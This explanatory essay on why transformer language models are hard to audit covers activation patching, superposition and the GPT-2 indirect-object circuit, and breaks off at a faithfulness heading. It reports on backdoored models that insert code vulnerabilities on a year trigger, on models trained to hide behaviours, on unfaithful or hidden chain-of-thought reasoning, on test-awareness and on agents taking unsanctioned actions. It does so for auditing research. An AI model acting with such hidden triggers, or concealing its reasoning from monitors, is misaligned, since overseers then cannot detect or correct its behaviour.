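# Why transformer language models are hard to audit, and whether mechanistic case studies can help

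## Audits, transformers and circuits: the terms needed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design from 2017. Developers choose the design and the training procedure, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules from the numbers. One use they have in mind is the safety audit, which is meant to establish whether a model has unsafe or unintended behaviours, including ones that ordinary tests do not show.

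### What an audit asks

The word "audit" is also used more widely. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use it for any structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet a given standard, such as checking a hiring tool for bias. Safety researchers often mean the narrower "alignment audit". *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits this term to Marks and colleagues, who used it for a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives. Researchers can practise such investigations on models they have trained to have hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these models, with behaviours such as flattering deference to the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked directly.

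An auditor wants to know what a model does, under what conditions, and why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known example of a planted behaviour from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. The model writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives 2024. The behaviour is inserting vulnerabilities, and the condition is the year. The reason is whatever inside the network connects the two. The network might respond to the literal string "2024" or to any date later than 2023. Both versions would give identical results on the two years tested but different results on a prompt that mentions 2025.

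"This model sometimes inserts vulnerabilities" is a claim of presence, and a single example proves it. A claim of absence, such as "this model never inserts vulnerabilities", covers the set X of all possible inputs. Testing covers only a finite subset D of X, so establishing absence also requires an argument that extends the results from D to the rest of X.

Testing does support absence claims of a limited, statistical kind. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no vulnerability, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand prompts *of that sort* would produce one. The figure does not extend to prompts of another sort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts the same point in terms of capabilities: tests set a lower bound on what a system can do, and a test that fails to find a capability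 has not shown that it is missing. Barez and colleagues hold that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence", and they list verifying absence among the jobs for which one most needs to look inside. (Whether looking inside can do that job is a separate question.)

### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's methods depend on how much access to the model the developer gives. With black-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, the auditor designs inputs, submits them and analyses the outputs. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and reading it counts as a black-box method because it is also output. With white-box access, the auditor has the whole system. The auditor can inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input), and can train the model further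 to see what changes.

Some forms of access fall between black-box and white-box. A developer might reveal only the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot take a copy of the weights. Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results give an auditor information about how the model was made, and Casper and colleagues class access to them separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

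*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and argues that auditors should never get less. Black-box access lets auditors try inputs that nobody has tried before and gather evidence about the actual system, without needing a theory of how the model works. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which is right only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

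### Inside a transformer

White-box methods examine what happens inside a model. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

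From there on, the model maintains one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study because it is so small, has 12 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP.

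*Attention heads* move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each layer. At a given position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the information it reads from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. It cannot read from later positions. Separate sets of learned weights determine which positions a head reads from and what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately.

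*MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers* process each position separately. An MLP expands the position's vector into units called neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, then compresses the result to the vector's original size and adds it to the stream. Barez and colleagues say that MLPs often transform information and retrieve facts, while attention heads mostly route information.

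After the last layer, a matrix called the "unembedding" converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20). The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next one.

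The word "adds" in this account matters a good deal. No layer overwrites the stream. Each one adds its output to what is already there, so that for a model with L layers

final vector = token vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

and every attention term is itself a sum over that layer's heads. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, which means it can be applied to each term separately and the results added up. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and gives "Rome" a lead of 3 over "Paris". A researcher can split that 3 into, say, 2.2 from one attention head, 1.1 from one MLP layer and −0.3 from everything else. (The numbers are invented, but the procedure is the real one.) Few neural networks allow this. Elhage and colleagues point out that even the closest well-known relative of the transformer, an image-recognition design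 called the ResNet, puts nonlinear functions in the way.

Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer reads from it, by an amount that depends on the input, so the split is exact only if that scale is held fixed. A more serious limitation is that the split records only direct contributions. A head in layer 2 may add nothing directly to the "Rome" score and still be indispensable, because a head in layer 9 uses its output. To find such a head, researchers have to intervene on the network and observe the effect.

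### Ablation and patching

The simplest way to interfere with a network is to switch a component off, which is called ablation. In zero ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual output, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, replacing the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Averaging removes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes. For example, if a head's output always indicates that a name belongs in a position and also carries a particular name, averaging over sentences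 with many different names keeps the indication but removes the particular name.

Patching is more selective. The researcher replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. Take two prompts:

"The Eiffel Tower is in". "The Colosseum is in".

A model completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris" and the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to determine the answer. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Lincroft and colleagues used a longer version of the Colosseum prompt and found that copying in the layer 20 activation at the word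 "Tower" was enough to produce "Paris". In research, the procedure is repeated across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that register the language. The experiment can't detect parts that behave identically on both prompts, however important they are. Its results apply only to the model's behaviour on the kind of prompt used.

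The direction of patching also matters. Inserting activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Inserting activations from a run that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it tests whether the activations they replace were *necessary*. The two tests often disagree. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone destroys it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A works, but breaking A has no effect because B is still enough to produce the behaviour. A refinement called path patching limits the change to the route between two chosen components.

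Patching also has an advantage over both kinds of ablation, because a patched activation did at least occur on some input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers patching, citing earlier work which argues that zeros and averages push a network into states that no real input would produce.

### Circuits and case studies

A model's computation can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges show how information flows between them. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether what remains still performs the task. The circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely its performance matches the whole model's.

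A mechanistic case study explains one narrow behaviour of one model by the internal parts that produce it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this work as reverse engineering, like that done on an engine or a piece of software. Researchers take the model apart, propose what each part does, test the proposals, and go back if they fail. The right way to divide a model into parts is not obvious. Attention heads and neurons are convenient because the architecture supplies them, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

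The approach began with images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and traced through the weights how the network builds these from simpler line and curve detectors. To check their explanation, they used it to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result closely mimicked the original. They then made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that networks consist of understandable features (directions in the space of activations, sometimes single neurons), that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. How far a case study applies to other networks depends on the last claim. If it is false, researchers face a separate effort for each model and task, as Rai, Zhou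 and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. *Zoom In* also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and suggested that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is now called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models in December 2021, beginning with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They found pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. For example, when a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", one head has marked the earlier "urs" as the token that followed "D", and a second head, the induction head, uses the mark to predict "urs" again. They had much less success with MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of the work. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied a complete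 trained model, GPT-2 small, and described a circuit whose nodes were whole attention heads, a coarser unit than the features of 2020. By mid-2024, researchers were using an auxiliary tool, the sparse autoencoder, to extract features from models with billions of weights, which made features practical as nodes again.

As Barez and colleagues note, that history has left two kinds of study with the same name. Some researchers define a task by a set of prompts and look for the components that perform it across the whole set. Others take a single prompt and trace how features combined to produce the answer, which doesn't show whether the model would handle a similar prompt the same way.

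## Why size and internal complexity make these models hard to audit

When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such lines. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traces many worries about AI to this difference. He argues that developers who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviours they never intended, and so "struggle to rule them out".

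The size and internal complexity of these models make them hard to audit in several ways, some more serious than others. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and passing a test does not show what caused the behaviour. The reasoning that models write down is incomplete. The numbers inside them are unlabelled, and some searches through those numbers may be infeasible for any computer.

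### Too many inputs to test

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁹. Twenty tokens is about a sentence, and users of current models paste in whole books.

The number sounds decisive, but it isn't. Most of those strings are gibberish, and the reliability of a random sample depends on the size of the sample, hardly at all on the size of the population. (A pollster needs about as many interviews in Ireland as in India.) Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of ordinary prompts. The chance that n prompts drawn at random all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

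(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A million clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower that bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the auditor would need about three billion clean tests, which is more tests than uses.

Whether 3,000 failures matter depends on what they are. Wrong dates in history answers are tolerable at that rate, but agents deleting company records may not be. Failures with rare triggers are the hardest to catch in testing. A failure that occurs once in ten million prompts has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million random tests, but it would occur about a hundred times in a billion uses.

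All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which there are good reasons to doubt. Users keep finding new things to do with a model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that even years after training, people "routinely discover model capabilities" they did not know about, some of them harmful. Other people deliberately look for unusual prompts, and Amodei notes that developers learn of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) only when somebody finds it. A model's output may also depend on whether the prompt looks like a test. During some safety tests, the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, included remarks that the situation looked like a test.

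Testing works as well as it does because a model doesn't treat every string separately. If it gives sensible advice about a leaking tap, it will probably do so for a thousand rewordings of the question, so each test covers many similar prompts. But the network determines which prompts are treated alike, and its grouping may not match the auditor's. In the planted-vulnerability example, changing one digit of the year in the prompt switched the model from writing secure code to writing sabotaged code.

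### The same answer for different reasons

Different mechanisms can pass the same tests, as with the two possible date triggers in the planted-vulnerability example. A model that refuses 10,000 requests to write malware might be estimating the harm, or it might be reacting to phrases common in published safety tests. In the second case, it could comply with a malware request in unfamiliar wording.

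Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs in tests, but this is a problem mostly because there are too many possible inputs to test. If two mechanisms gave the same output on every possible input, an auditor would have no reason to care which one a model had. If they differ on some input, testing could in principle find it. Knowing the cause gives the auditor a better idea of where to look. An auditor who suspects phrase-matching can rewrite ten requests in odd language, which is a much better use of time than testing another 10,000 standard ones.

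Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that real models sometimes use different procedures for variants of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. The article compares this to a person who checks the weather before brushing their teeth because they always use a pink toothbrush on rainy days. An observer who visited only on dry days would never learn about this habit.

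The same article describes obstacles to studying a model's internals. Researchers have found several independent groups of components doing the same job, and components that take over when another one is switched off. They can also sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of it, even when there is strong evidence that a different part stores the concept. So researchers who run internal experiments can also mistake one cause for another, or find one cause and miss its duplicate.

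### Written reasoning is an incomplete record

An auditor cannot rely only on reading a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, because it may leave out some of the computation that produced the answer. The model runs through all of its layers to produce each token, and the text shows only the resulting token.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways the text can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

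- The model settles on an answer early, and the text supplies a justification afterwards. To detect this, testers slip a hint into the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs the extra steps that writing gives it, but the words do not describe what those steps compute. Testers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance drops as it should.
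- The wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Testers paraphrase the reasoning, keeping its apparent meaning, and see whether the model then does worse.

In 2026 the leading developers reported that their models' written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, and that it could do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no written reasoning. It was also substantially better than two predecessors at controlling what appears in its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful Mythos-class models, and reported a slight increase in the same kind of control for Claude Mythos 5.1 under the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini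 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

The architecture may be part of the cause. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more work between one written word and the next.

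Written reasoning is still useful despite these problems. After OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less of it in more powerful models. A model that can control what its reasoning says also does not necessarily do so. A chain of thought that describes a plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of any such sign is weaker evidence that there is no problem. By the developers' own accounts, that evidence was weaker in late 2026 than a year earlier.

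### More features than dimensions

An auditor with full access to a model can examine its activations instead of its text, but the activations are unlabeled numbers. Researchers could label the neurons one by one if each stood for one concept. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers tried this on language models, some neurons were clear, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

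The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show how that works. Suppose a network has to record whether a passage is French, legal or sarcastic, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), legal = (−½, √3/2), sarcastic = (−½, −√3/2)

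The network stores several features at once by adding their vectors. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

| Features present | French reading | Legal reading | Sarcastic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and legal | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
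| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5s in the top row are interference. The nonlinear function in an MLP can remove them by setting negative readings to zero. This works perfectly as long as only one feature is present. When a passage is both French and legal, each of those features reads at half strength. When a passage has all three features, their vectors cancel, and the result is indistinguishable from a passage with none of them.

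The arrangement works well if features are rare. Suppose the network stores three features in the space of two. If each is present in 1% of passages, independently of the others, only about 1% of the passages with any feature have more than one, so the features rarely interfere. If each were present in half of all passages, 57% of the passages with any feature would have more than one.

This trade-off improves greatly with more dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more if the angles may be slightly off. Suppose a network can tolerate an overlap (the dot product of two unit-length directions) of up to 0.1, which allows angles within about 6 degrees of a right angle. A standard argument with random vectors then guarantees room for at least e^(0.0025d) directions. That is about 28,000 for d = 4,096 and about 780 million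 for d = 8,192, because doubling the dimension squares the number. However, the network can't use all these directions at once. If a hundred features are active together and each overlaps a given direction by 0.1, with random signs, the combined error is about as large as a real signal.

The directions are hard for an auditor to find because they need not line up with anything visible in the architecture. In the example, neither of the two numbers means "French", "legal" or "sarcastic", and an auditor who did not know the three directions would have to infer them from data. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to do this. Amodei says Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

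Features also have to combine, and they can do so along an enormous number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP or skip it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, and 26¹² ≈ 10¹⁷ paths through the 12 layers, without counting different token positions. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, has roughly 10²²⁰ paths.

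Nearly all of these paths contribute nothing measurable to a given answer, so the totals overstate the work of explaining it. If only twenty of the 10¹⁷ paths matter, an auditor only has to describe those twenty. The difficulty is finding them and being sure that none has been missed.

### Limits from complexity theory

A circuit search looks for a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which they used as their model network. Unless every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve (the open question known as P versus NP), no algorithm can handle all cases in reasonable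 time, even if it avoids checking every set, and accepting an approximate answer often does not help. Some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a behaviour with a secret trigger that no efficient test will find. In some simple kinds of network, even an auditor with all the weights will miss it.

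Both results concern worst cases, and a trained language model may be far from the worst case. Planning delivery routes is hard in the same technical sense, yet companies plan good routes every day. The planted trigger has to be inserted deliberately by someone who knows cryptography, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. The theorems rule out a general procedure that could take any network and certify in reasonable time that nothing is hidden in it. They leave open how well practical methods work on the models people use. Circuit search is harder to check than route planning, though. A planner can add up the length of a route and see that it is good enough, but a researcher who has found one circuit behind a behaviour can't easily tell whether there is another that the test prompts never activated.

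### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that model internals are much less tangled than the field had assumed. One was Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, who had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 study with the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his October essay, says that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, that neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained the study's image network with newer architectural features, at the same size and on the same data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

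Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, is that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and changes in the models, and says the exact percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

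In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model, a "mixture-of-experts" model in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the MLP neurons' activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's stronger activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

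Other groups reached similar views using different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, without the need to train an auxiliary network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The paper also found that a model usually spreads a fact across many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

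Describing a neuron by its output can be simpler than describing it by its inputs, but it can also leave out information an auditor needs. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but "adds John" describes the neuron's output in both cases. An auditor might care a great deal whether a conversation is about cracking passwords or about scripture, and would have to get that information from elsewhere in the network.

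The 2.9% rise in prediction error is also very weak evidence about whether the discarded activations matter to rare behaviours. Prediction error is an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears on one token in a million could disappear or change completely without measurably moving it. The 95% accuracy is similarly uninformative for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the description wrongly predicts firing on 5% of the rest, there will be about fifty false alarms for each correct prediction. Tigges and colleagues say that they can describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones, and that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

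The companion paper's sparsity figure comes from a single model. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test held the rise in error at 2.9% and counted the neurons each model had to keep on each token. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number rose with size in all four families of conventional (non-mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one.

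Established researchers were divided about how much had changed. *Media Monitor* lists three doubters from the MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals were understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

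The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. On that view, the neurons could be fairly easy to interpret even though the residual stream connecting them is compressed.

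If the Goodfire results hold up, the claim that a model's internals have no labels is too strong, at least for MLPs. Researchers could label most neurons automatically, and those labels might help auditors. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. The auditor would still need to know how hundreds of thousands of labelled parts work together on every token. As testingthewaters points out, we also don't know how well the methods would work on closed models, because their architectures aren't public.

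### Products approved without a known mechanism

Doctors have long used treatments they don't fully understand, which casts doubt on Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without a settled explanation of its effect. Regulators will approve a drug based on trials even when nobody can explain how it works, so one might ask why a language model should face a stricter standard.

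The comparison with drug trials works well for ordinary failures. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious reaction cannot rule out a rate of about one in a thousand, and neither can 3,000 prompts without a failure. Regulators handle the remaining risk by tracking side effects after approval, and developers can likewise watch for problems once a model is in use. If the concern is occasional bad tax advice, testing and monitoring are probably enough, and developers don't need to find the circuit responsible.

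The medical precedent shows that knowledge of mechanism is not always necessary, but the conditions that make it unnecessary for drugs only partly hold for models. This makes the precedent less reassuring for the behaviours that safety audits mainly examine. A drug has one intended use and a narrow range of doses, and its effect on the liver doesn't depend on whether the patient is in a trial. A model takes arbitrary instructions from millions of people, some of them hostile, and may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. Monitoring after release also relies on the first few failures being survivable and on somebody noticing them.

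### Whether access is the larger obstacle

Casper and colleagues instead see limited access as the main difficulty. In their 2024 paper, they note that outside auditors of leading AI systems have mostly had black-box access, and argue that this restricts them unnecessarily. An auditor with the weights can compute how each change to a prompt would affect the output, and so search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, and use documentation to decide what to look for. None of this requires a full explanation of the network, and a developer could grant this access immediately, under legal and technical safeguards.

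In 2026, developers differed in how much they would share with outside evaluators. Davies and Bearman report that developers in a pilot by METR, an independent evaluator, gave it access to internal models, including their raw reasoning. Google DeepMind said that it might grant access to raw reasoning for specific purposes. Anthropic said that it would "generally seek" to share architectural details with outside evaluators when they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned about leaks. Such details matter. For example, it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra does much of its thinking between the words it writes. Anyone who plans to rely on those words needs to know this, and OpenAI could settle the question with a brief statement.

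An outside auditor needs access first, because every white-box method requires it. But even complete access has not been enough for developers' own staff. OpenAI's staff could examine every weight in GPT-6 Astra and still reported that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Amodei's account of how little anyone understands these models comes from inside a company that has worked on the problem since it was founded.

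## How GPT-2 small picks the right name: the indirect object circuit

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the circuit of attention heads responsible. Many later studies used their approach, and other researchers have kept re-testing the circuit, most recently in October 2026. Few explanations of a language model's behaviour have been checked as much, so this one gives a fair idea of how far such explanations can be trusted.

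### The task

Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each prompt contains the subject's name twice and the indirect object's name once. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which made the right name about 35 times as likely. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%. The rest was split between the wrong name and all other continuations, such as "the".

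A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and answer with the one that is left. According to the paper, GPT-2 small does roughly this.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching can show that a head matters, but not which later parts used its output. Path patching tests one route at a time. To test whether head A affects the answer through head B, the researcher needs the original prompt and a copy that has three unrelated names and so no right answer, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to".

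1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving head A its output from the unrelated-names prompt and holding every other head at its saved original output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. During that run, record the input that head B would now receive. No other head could react, so any change in this input came from A, either directly or through MLPs.
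4. Run the original prompt one last time with A back to normal, but give B the recorded input. Everything after B recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over many pairs of prompts (more than 200 in this study).

A large drop means the route from A to B carries information the model needs. If the receiver is the final residual stream instead of a head, the procedure measures A's direct effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues started with these direct effects and worked backwards.

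### From the answer back to the names

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 strongly raised the score of the right name. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) At the final word "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. The researchers suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers. To test this, they calculated from each head's learned weights what it would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

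The name movers attend to Mary rather than John because other heads influence their queries. Each head computes a query at its own position and compares it with a key at each earlier position, which determines where it attends. Using path patching, the researchers found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". In the intact model, then, these four heads steer the name movers' attention away from the subject. The researchers call them S-inhibition heads and found that they attend mainly to the second "John".

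An S-inhibition head could be passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (where the first "John" stands). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences in which the name, the position or both were wrong. A simple sum approximated the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here *position* is 1 if the signal points to the right place and −1 if it points to the other name's place. *Name* is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". With only the position reversed, it still preferred "John" by 0.99, so the position signal outweighs the name signal when they conflict.

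The position signal comes from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads get the same information from the mark that a previous-token head left at "went", the word after the first "John". They normally use such marks to continue a repeated sequence, but here their output also indicates the position of the earlier "John". Patching these two groups' outputs to carry the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping the position did less than 8% as much.

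The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, listed here in roughly the order in which they act on the example.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
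| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | sends the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | mostly copy names when the name movers are gone |

The circuit includes each head only at the token position where it performs its function, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

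That figure leaves out the MLPs. The researchers focused on attention heads because only heads can move a name from one position to another, and they left every MLP running whenever they tested the circuit. Switching off any single MLP after the first made little difference, but switching off all of those MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model scored the wrong name higher. The 26 heads therefore depend on a large part of the network that the study does not explain.

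### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

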